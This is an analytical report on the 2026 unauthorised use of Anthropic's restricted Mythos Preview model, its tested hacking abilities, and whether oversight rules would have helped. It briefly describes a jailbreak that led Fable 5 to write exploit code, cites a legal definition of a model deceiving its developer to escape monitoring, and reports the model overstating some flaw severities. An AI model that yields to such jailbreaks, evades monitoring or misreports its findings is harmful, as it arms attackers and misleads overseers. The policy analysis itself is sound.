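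Most of the centre's advice would have been sound even without the breach. It told agencies to turn on multi-factor authentication and replace default passwords at once, then to shorten their patching times within 30 to 90 days. It also told them to examine their dependence on outside service providers within 90 days, which was the advice closest to the lesson of the breach. The centre acknowledged that public bodies patch slowly because taking their systems offline can hurt the people who rely on them. It also gave the model's release date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

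AUSCERT, an Australian organisation that helps its members respond to cyber incidents, was more cautious. It wrote in its *Week in review* (2026) on 24 April that the report, if accurate, showed how hard it is to contain advanced AI tools even after a limited release. The case does show that a short list of approved users doesn't guarantee containment, though one case cannot establish how often restricted releases fail.

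Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, which sells software that detects attacks, thought it was a mistake to focus on one model. "Threat actors do not need this system", she told Information Security Buzz, because another sufficiently capable model, or several weaker ones combined, would work as well. AUSCERT's newsletter included an example that partly supports her. A researcher had used Claude to find a 13-year-old flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. ActiveMQ's developers patched the flaw in early April, and on 16 April CISA warned that attackers were exploiting it. This shows that people could already find serious flaws with AI assistance, but it doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

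In its article of 28 April, Lawyers Weekly's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), the Australian security firm dotSec compares the model with SATAN, a program that Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in 1995 to scan networks for weaknesses. SATAN helped attackers, as many people had feared, but defenders also used it and got better at finding and fixing problems, so the contest between the two sides went on much as before.

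The comparison is a useful reminder that security tools have caused alarm before. It is weakest on who had the tool, which mattered most in April. Anyone could download SATAN, so a bank could scan its network with the same program an attacker used. Most banks could not do the same with Mythos Preview. SATAN also looked for known weaknesses, whereas Mythos Preview could find unknown ones and write exploits for them.

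dotSec also argued that organisations should worry about the attacks that already succeed. It cited a 2025 report by Verizon in which intruders used stolen credentials to get into 22% of the breaches studied. For flaws in VPNs and other devices at the edge of a network, organisations took a median of 32 days to install a patch, while the median time before attackers exploited such flaws was zero days. These figures support dotSec's advice to get the basics right. They describe attacks from before Mythos Preview existed, though, so they cannot show how much such a model would add. dotSec itself called the model's abilities a genuine "step change".

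An ordinary break-in can still have serious consequences. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, told Information Security Buzz that "the stakes here scale with the asset". A lapse that might have exposed a customer list at another company here exposed a tool for finding and combining software flaws.

### What the commentators were selling

Several people in the Information Security Buzz collection recommended the kind of product or service that their own firm offers.

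| Commentator | What the firm sells | What the commentator stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ram Varadarajan, Acalvio | Decoys that expose intruders | "Deception infrastructure" inside the network |
| Agnidipta Sarkar, ColorTokens | Software that divides networks into small zones | Dividing networks so that intruders cannot spread |
| Nicole Carignan, Darktrace | Software that detects attacks | Detecting exploitation as the only workable defence left |
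| Heath Renfrow, Fenix24 | Recovery after cyberattacks | Whether a company could recover a compromised system |
| John Gallagher, Viakoo | Security for connected devices | The danger to industrial systems and connected devices |

Lindner's firm also gains when companies worry about their software, dotSec sells security services, and IANS sells advice to security teams. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and people who work on a problem every day often know it best. But the table is a reason to trust these commentators more on what went wrong than on what to buy. Most of them blamed access through an outside firm, while the remedies they proposed varied with the products they sold.

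Their agreement on the cause is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they had all read the same reporting and none claimed to have examined Anthropic's systems. The commentators with no security product to sell were no better informed. Gruber relied on reports from Bloomberg and The Verge, Schappert got the month of the breach wrong, and California's officials got the release date wrong.

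## How close were AI-enabled attacks?

Most people who commented on Mythos Preview in April 2026 accepted that it was good at finding software flaws, but they disagreed about how soon attackers would benefit. Some expected serious attacks within weeks or months, and some thought AI-enabled attacks had already begun. Others thought a better model would not remove attackers' main obstacles. By December, comparable models had spread about as fast as worried officials had expected, but the financial panic they feared had not happened.

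### Which attack people had in mind

On 7 April, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the coming transition "may be tumultuous", but they gave no date. They thought attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if developers released such models carelessly, and that defenders would benefit more in the long run.

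Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said on 24 April that the threat had already arrived. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Anthropic's AI by the end of 2025, which gave her claim some support. The security firm dotSec pointed instead to stolen passwords and slow patching, which let attackers in with or without a better model.

These positions are partly about different attacks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Members of the Discord group could have attacked someone from the day they gained access, so the risk they posed depended on their intentions. They had reportedly attacked nobody, and by 28 April Anthropic had said it had cut off their access.

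Anyone else attacking with Mythos Preview would have needed another stolen login, a dishonest user at an approved organisation, or the kind of secret foreign access that some specialists inferred from the breach. An attack with a comparable model required none of these. Its timing depended on how soon other developers built such a model, which Anthropic could not control by securing its own.

### What the British tests showed

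The best independent evidence in April came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* on 13 April, eight days before Bloomberg's report. AISI tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

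The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

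Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI cautioned that the result did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Decoder reported that AISI was building harder tests with active defences.

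On 15 April, six days before the breach became public, two British ministers used AISI's work to warn businesses in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*. Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AISI now thought the capabilities of the most advanced models were doubling every four months, compared with an earlier figure of eight months. At the new rate, capabilities would increase eightfold in a year rather than roughly threefold. The ministers did not explain what was doubling, though, and an eightfold increase on a test would not necessarily mean eight times as many successful attacks.

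The ministers expected AI to change the threat quickly, but thought familiar defences would still work against it. They asked companies to discuss cybersecurity at board level, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. Most successful attacks, they wrote, exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords.

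### Finding flaws and fixing them

Mozilla's post *The zero-days are numbered* was encouraging for defenders. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its web browser, Firefox 150, after an early version of Mythos Preview found them. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla published the post on 21 April at 18:29 UTC, about three hours before Bloomberg reported the breach.

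An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few rights. The 271 vulnerabilities were therefore not 271 ready-made attacks. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in May, classed 180 of them as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla generally did not build exploits to find out which flaws an attacker could use. Mozilla's logs also showed the model repeatedly trying an escape route that engineers had closed by changing the browser's design.

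Mozilla argued that defenders could now win "decisively". Any program contains a finite number of flaws, and an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model did. If a machine can find all of a program's flaws cheaply, attackers lose the advantage they used to get from spending months looking for one.

This argument works best for an organisation that can keep up with the repairs. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Firefox also updates itself on its users' computers. A volunteer project doesn't have a workforce that size, and a bank can't restart its payment system as easily as a user restarts a browser.

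Anthropic's own figures were less encouraging, with over 99% of the flaws it had found still unpatched on 7 April. Its own procedure was part of the reason. Carlini and colleagues had people check the most serious findings before reporting them, so many maintainers probably did not know about the flaws yet. Most attackers did not know about them either, but anyone with access to Mythos Preview could run the same kind of search and might find some of the same flaws.

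By 22 May, more of the delay came after flaws had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, and that maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). Each patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most of the reports were recent.

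The model also overstated some of its findings. Reviewers examined 1,752 reported flaws that it had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for 62%. About 9% were not flaws at all. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of a sample of 198 reports. Even at the lower rate, Anthropic expected the open-source code it had already scanned to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

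### Australia's assessment of 30 April

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also gives cybersecurity advice, assessed much of this evidence nine days after Bloomberg's report, in an update to guidance from 9 April (ASD, 2026). The update discussed Mythos Preview and other new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but did not mention the breach.

ASD accepted AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was a meaningful advance. It judged that the model was the first to link individual tasks into a complete intrusion without help, though it was not dramatically better than earlier models at the tasks themselves. ASD also stressed that the tests had no active defenders, that expert users still made a difference, and that existing defences could slow an AI-enabled attack if organisations set them up properly.

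ASD was more reassuring on one point than AISI's post justified. It wrote that the model frequently failed to progress in divided or more complex networks, particularly between office IT and industrial equipment. AISI had reported only that the model got stuck in the IT part of the Cooling Tower simulation, and had warned against concluding much from that. Within weeks, the newer version completed the simulation.

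ASD concluded from Mozilla's results that AI mainly speeds up the discovery and use of flaws and does not introduce new kinds of attack. It also noted that Mythos Preview kept improving in AISI's tests as it received more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker's ability would therefore depend increasingly on time and money. ASD thought running a frontier model might still cost too much for most individuals, but that this was changing rapidly.

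ASD's most important finding on timing concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers had shown that inexpensive open-weight models could already reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for discovering vulnerabilities. ASD concluded that it was "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors would be many months behind. Better security at Anthropic would not have stopped attackers from using these models, because nobody can cut off access to a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

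ASD did not name the researchers or the models, and its finding was about discovering flaws, not exploiting them. Anthropic's tests suggest this difference matters. When Carlini and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known Firefox flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. An attacker with a cheap model in April may therefore have been much closer to finding flaws than to building a working attack. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) likewise reported that some open-source models were finding bugs about as well as Mythos, but did not report the same about exploits.

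ASD gave organisations six pieces of advice:

- regularly check that basic security measures work;
- expose fewer systems to networks they do not trust;
- install patches promptly;
- build layers of defence that limit an intruder's movement;
- rehearse their response to an attack;
- use AI, where appropriate, to find flaws in their own software.

ASD added that no single measure gave complete protection, and that some organisations would have to rethink processes outside their security teams. But it wrote that organisations with mature security practices remained "significantly more resilient". ASD therefore expected attackers to have such models soon, but thought ordinary defences would still limit what they could do with them.

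### What changes when an exploit takes hours

Banks worried about speed because an attacker can study a newly released fix and build an exploit before a bank installs it. If the bank needs P days after the release to install the fix, and the attacker needs E days to build the exploit, the bank is exposed for P − E days, or not at all if it finishes first.

In the past, E was often measured in weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published on 8 June, gives several examples. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear. The security firm Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of the 25 flaws it studied had taken a month or more to exploit.

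Xiao and colleagues then gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The model built working exploits for eight of the flaws those patches fixed. It finished the first in just under an hour and had all eight after roughly 12 hours.

The table applies these times to an imaginary bank. The installation times are assumptions. The exploit times are Mandiant's figure of a month, the two weeks for Citrix Bleed and the 12 hours from the Firefox test.

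| Days the bank takes to install the fix | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if it takes 14 days | Days exposed if it takes 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0 | 16 | 29.5 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A bank that takes 14 days to patch a flaw used to be safe from an attacker who needed a month to exploit it. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the bank is exposed for 13.5 days. Patching twice as fast would still leave it exposed for 6.5 days, so the bank also needs other defences, such as dividing its network so that one compromised machine does not give the attacker access to the rest.

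*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a July study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that almost 20 critical vulnerabilities a day were published after 1 April, up from about 10 a day in 2022–25. The BIS is owned by central banks, but the views in the study are the authors' own.

Suppose that 1% of those 20 daily flaws affect the bank, or one every five days. If each leaves it exposed for 13.5 days, about 2.7 are open at any moment. If Mythos Preview could exploit 8 in 21 of them, as it did in a test on Windows, an attacker with the model would have a working exploit for about one of the bank's flaws at any given time. If exploits took a month to develop, the attacker would have none that worked against the bank.

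In the Windows test, Xiao and colleagues gave the model 21 patches without the program's source code. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of those and gained full control through one. Banks that postpone fixes because of such ratings may therefore leave exploitable flaws unpatched.

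Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so an attacker can see a fix before users receive it. In the cases studied, the median wait for a release was 19 days, which left even users who installed updates immediately exposed in the meantime. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly small updates.

These tests measured only part of an attack. A criminal would still have to find a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript component alone, without the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also reported the fastest of three attempts at each stage, and were testing their own company's model.

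Faster exploits also change little for some flaws. The Verizon figures that dotSec cited imply that organisations were already exposed for about a month to flaws in their network-edge devices. AI is most dangerous for flaws that used to take weeks of expert work to exploit, and dotSec was right that many attackers had never needed to wait for that work.

### What had happened by late 2026

Neither the BIS study nor the Associated Press report on the November outages mentions an attack by the Discord group. This is limited reassurance, because an exploit does not show which model wrote it. Aldasoro and colleagues note that attackers do not report themselves and that breach data contain more information about the type of incident than about the tools used.

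The prediction that other developers would catch up quickly proved correct. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and also took over AISI's simulated company network in some attempts. On AISI's expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, Aldasoro and colleagues give success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview in its April post. By either figure, the two models were about equally good, so by the end of April Anthropic's restrictions covered only one of at least two models with these abilities.

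Many criminals could also afford an attempt. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that a full attack with Mythos Preview would use $5,000 to $10,000 of computing. If it succeeded 3 times in 10, as in AISI's first test, each success against an undefended network would cost roughly $17,000 to $33,000. They estimated that an attempt with cheaper models such as DeepSeek could cost as little as $50 to $100, but the cost per success could still be high if those models rarely complete the attack.

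The BIS study has less evidence about actual attacks. Its count of critical vulnerabilities measures what people found and published, and much of the increase may have come from defenders. The study also cautions that the software industry and the number of security researchers have grown. Reported data breaches rose sharply in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. The study makes a stronger case for why attackers might gain, which is that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

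Mythos identified certain flaws in classified US government systems within hours during a joint test by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, a US official said in AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a broader claim at a hearing on 11 June, when he said that Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

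Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, wrote that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted not adding caveats. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* recounts how social media users nevertheless turned the remark into a story that someone had hacked the NSA. The test is good evidence that Mythos could quickly find flaws in carefully protected systems, but it does not show that an outsider with the model could have got into them.

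Later in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, so presenting these abilities as common helped their case. GPT-5.5's results at least partly support their description.

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October is a harder case. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) attributed the theft to North Koreans and expected AI to "turbocharge" such thefts soon, which suggests he did not think it already had. The next day, Cabral (2026) reported the company's own explanation in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security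 executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacked AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

Other researchers told Bloomberg that the hackers' recent techniques pointed to wider use of AI, possibly to choose which companies to rob, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). Both views could be right, since hackers can use AI to pick a victim and then get in by deceiving its staff. In these accounts, the weak points were job interviews and a tool that Binance itself had installed. Officials had described a different kind of attack in April, in which a model finds an unknown flaw and exploits it.

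Better evidence exists that attackers had begun to exploit the patch window with AI. In November Google reported that hackers were using language models to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they fix, according to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Xiao and colleagues tested this technique in June. The Associated Press report does not give the models the hackers used or how often the technique succeeded.

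The same report covers a series of outages that month. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' transactions. Apple, Marriott and the NSA had problems the next day. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or the work of criminals. Someone did attack an unclassified CIA system, but it was not clear who was responsible.

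The JPMorgan outage came closest to what Katayama had feared in April. It unsettled the financial system for a while, but the bank fixed the problem and no general loss of confidence followed. As far as the bank knew, no one had attacked it. Her worry that trouble at one bank could alarm others was reasonable, but by December no AI-enabled attack had seriously tested it.

Hurried repairs caused some of the disruption. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations rushed to install the fixes. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that this caused some limited outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said installing the fixes was also why some NSA systems failed to restart, though the NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix that it had begun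 installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

Canada's bank supervisor had warned in April that frequent patching could lead to outages, and events supported that warning. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, wrote that the frightening part was the absence of an attacker. A bank that installs fixes in seven days instead of 14 halves the time attackers have, but also halves its own time to find out whether a fix will break something.

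## Would tighter oversight have prevented the breach?

A rule requiring Anthropic to check that each contractor had permission to use each model would probably have kept the Discord group out. Most of the other measures proposed in 2026 would not have, because they deal with how dangerous a model is or which customers may use it. The laws in force in April probably did not require Anthropic to report the breach.

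### California's reporting rule did not fit

California, where Anthropic is based, enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

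- someone accesses, changes or copies the model weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer, outside a test, to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of these definitions covers the April breach, which reportedly did not involve the weights or cause any harm. A theft of the weights would have met the first definition only if someone had been hurt.

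A serious attack on a bank might not have counted as a catastrophic risk either. A single incident has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A thief who directed Mythos Preview step by step would arguably have been supervising it.

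The Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer", but the Act does not mention unauthorised use. If Anthropic chose to promise tighter control of contractors in its framework, it might have broken the law by failing to deliver it.

The gap may last, because California's Department of Technology only has to recommend updates to the Act's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, by 1 January 2027. Lawmakers would have to revisit the definition of an incident on their own initiative.

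### European law came closer on security than on reporting

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and to adequately protect those models against cyberattacks (SpringLex, 2024). An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Nothing reported about the group meets this test or the one in California's law.

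The duty to protect the model fits better. *Recital 115*, in the Act's preamble, lists unauthorised access and theft among the dangers that developers should consider. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, goes into more detail. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said while discussing the model on 17 April, four days before Bloomberg's report, that Anthropic had committed to the code.

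The code's security chapter, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits developers to guarding against outsiders and insiders. Its measures include multi-factor authentication, limits on account sharing and regular checks on who has access. Outside evaluators need "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". Some measures apply only to people with access to unreleased weights, and a lawyer could argue that a contractor who only sends prompts has no such access. Still, outsiders using an evaluator's permissions is close to what these measures are meant to prevent.

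The code is less clear about whether Anthropic had to tell anyone. Developers have five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", but only if their model's involvement led to the breach. In April, the breach came first and led to the use of the model. The episode resembles what the code calls a near miss, in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss does not require its own report, but a developer may have to update the risk report it gives the EU's AI Office if the near miss seriously weakens the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic could have maintained that the April episode did not seriously weaken that argument.

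It is also uncertain how far these rules applied to Mythos Preview. Regnier spoke of risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its enforcement powers began, as reported by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

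DORA, the EU regulation behind the ECB's July request to banks, gave supervisors no more power to deal with the problem. It requires financial firms to report major incidents involving their computer systems, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes, but the group had reportedly attacked no bank, so banks had no incident to report. DORA also requires banks to manage risks from their technology suppliers. But euro area banks did not have Mythos Preview, and the weak point was one of Anthropic's suppliers, not one of theirs.

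### No public body is known to have received a report

Nothing published shows that Anthropic formally reported the breach to California, the EU's AI Office or a US federal agency. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center listed the state's channel for reporting AI safety incidents in its 28 April bulletin, but did not say that anyone had used it to report the breach. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), but it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

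A confidential report is still possible. California exempts these reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Anthropic was also talking to several federal agencies about the model and may have told them about the breach informally.

### How five proposals would have fared

The judgements in this table assume that Bloomberg's source described the break-in correctly.

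| Proposal | Would it have stopped entry? | Would it have shortened the two weeks of use? | Would it have limited harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards for vendor environments | Probably, if enforced | Probably, if they included monitoring | Yes |
| Mandatory incident reporting | No | No, unless Anthropic noticed early | Somewhat, by alerting others |
| Government testing before release | No, unless it covered logins | No | Somewhat, by preparing defenders |
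| Vetting of users | Only if it covered contractors | Possibly, with checks at each login | Possibly |
| Export controls | No | Only by shutting the model down | Very little |

### Security standards for vendor environments

Correctly guessing where Anthropic had put Mythos Preview should not have been enough to use it. A server can check whether the account behind each request has permission to use that model, and refuse the request if it doesn't. The European code includes a measure of this kind, "explicitly authorising only required software and persons". If the contractor was cleared for Mythos Preview, the check would not have stopped the breach, and Anthropic would have needed another safeguard, such as restricting the account to one approved device.

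Monitoring might have caught the group even after it got in. An evaluator's account regularly used to build simple websites looks odd, especially if several people log in from different places. The code makes such use harder to spot because, to protect the integrity of outside tests, it bars developers from storing or analysing independent evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Developers could still track devices, locations and login times.

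Anthropic had already committed to the code and the group still got in, so another standard might only produce more paperwork. That is mainly an argument for inspection. In April the Commission had no power to enforce the rules, and the code calls for independent security reviews only where appropriate. Penetration tests of Anthropic's contractors, like those that banks undergo, would have had a good chance of finding a hole that hobbyists reportedly found on the model's first day.

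### Mandatory incident reporting

A reporting rule could not have kept the group out, and a developer can report only what it has noticed. Even if the breach had counted under California's law and Anthropic had spotted it on 7 April, the company would have had until 22 April to report it, a day after Bloomberg published its story. The European code's five-day limit would have expired on 12 April.

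Tighter oversight would have helped after the breach, by filling gaps in what officials and the public knew. Under the code, a report should include the start and end dates, the chain of events and the company's response. With that information, finance ministries and supervisors could have told banks whether the group was a threat to them, instead of relying on an anonymous source's description of its members.

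If a reporting rule counted every shared password as an incident, officials would receive too many trivial reports. Lawmakers could avoid this by covering only unauthorised use of models that a developer has withheld from the public for safety reasons, since few models meet that description. Reporting rules can also discourage companies from looking for intruders, which is harder to fix. When the deadline runs from the day of discovery, a company that does not look has nothing to report, so lawmakers would need to require monitoring as well.

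### Government testing before release

By April, governments had fairly good information about what Mythos Preview could do. AISI published its test results on 13 April, when the group behind the breach had reportedly been using the model for almost a week. More tests of the model's abilities would not have secured a contractor's login. They might have added to the risk, because each new team of testers needs access.

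Supporters of testing can answer that officials should examine the access controls as well as the model, and that earlier tests give banks and software makers more time to prepare, which would limit the harm from any intruder. Both points are reasonable, but testing also needs someone with the authority to act on the results. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, and TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that it was unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem. The EU's AI Office had begun enforcement with 36 people.

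### Vetting of users

Stricter vetting of Project Glasswing's members would not have prevented the breach, because the group behind it never applied to join. The checks would have had to cover contractors. The European code provides for background checks on some contractors, but a criminal record check might not have excluded someone with a hobbyist's interest in unreleased AI models.

Verifying identity at every login looks more promising. It would have stopped other members of the group from using the contractor's account on their own, though the contractor could still have typed requests for them.

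Critics of vetting usually say that it delays defenders and keeps out small ones, such as volunteer maintainers or rural hospitals. That is a good reason to keep checks light for widely available models, but a weaker reason to keep them light for evaluators of a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive sensitive technology, and American rules can treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Nobody has reported the nationalities of the group's members. A ban on foreign use would not have applied to any Americans in the group, and it would have forbidden any foreigners from doing something they already had no permission to do.

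Harsher penalties might have deterred the contractor, though Bloomberg's source already feared reprisal and the group still used the model for two weeks. Export controls are better suited to keeping a model from foreign customers who would otherwise sign up openly.

### The executive order of 2 June was voluntary

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, six weeks after Bloomberg's report. It mentions neither the breach nor Mythos Preview. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI czar (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

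The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to qualify. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

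It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. CISA was to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. These measures address several of the requests House members made on 13 May.

The framework would not have prevented the breach. If it had applied in April and Anthropic had joined, federal testers could have had access to Mythos Preview from about 8 March, but the contractor's account would still have worked. The order requires protection against insiders when the government handles a model, but it sets no equivalent requirement for developers' contractors and no duty to report incidents. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to prioritise people who use AI to break into computers, but the Discord group reportedly used its unauthorised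 access to reach the model itself.

### The export-control order of 12 June

The government acted far more forcefully ten days later. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order applied even to foreign nationals who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

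The order came more than seven weeks after Bloomberg's report and arose from the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5, not from the April breach. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The government explained its reasons only briefly. It said it was responding to the risk of jailbreaking, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026). Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, later told reporters that officials had worked to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 27 June 2026). The reported suspicion of Chinese access may also have been a reason.

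Anthropic disputed the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company said the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

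Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When it tried the same tasks on other models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers.

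There was still a case for caution, because Fable 5 was new and Anthropic had recently failed to keep outsiders away from a similar model. A shutdown could be lifted later, but a successful attack on a payment system might do permanent damage. The order was poorly targeted, though. As written, it let American criminals keep using Fable 5, and it took Mythos 5 away from defenders even though the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5.

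The security specialists who asked the government to lift the restrictions made the point about defenders most strongly. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they objected that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. The five Democratic senators did not complain about the administration's decisions on access until August.

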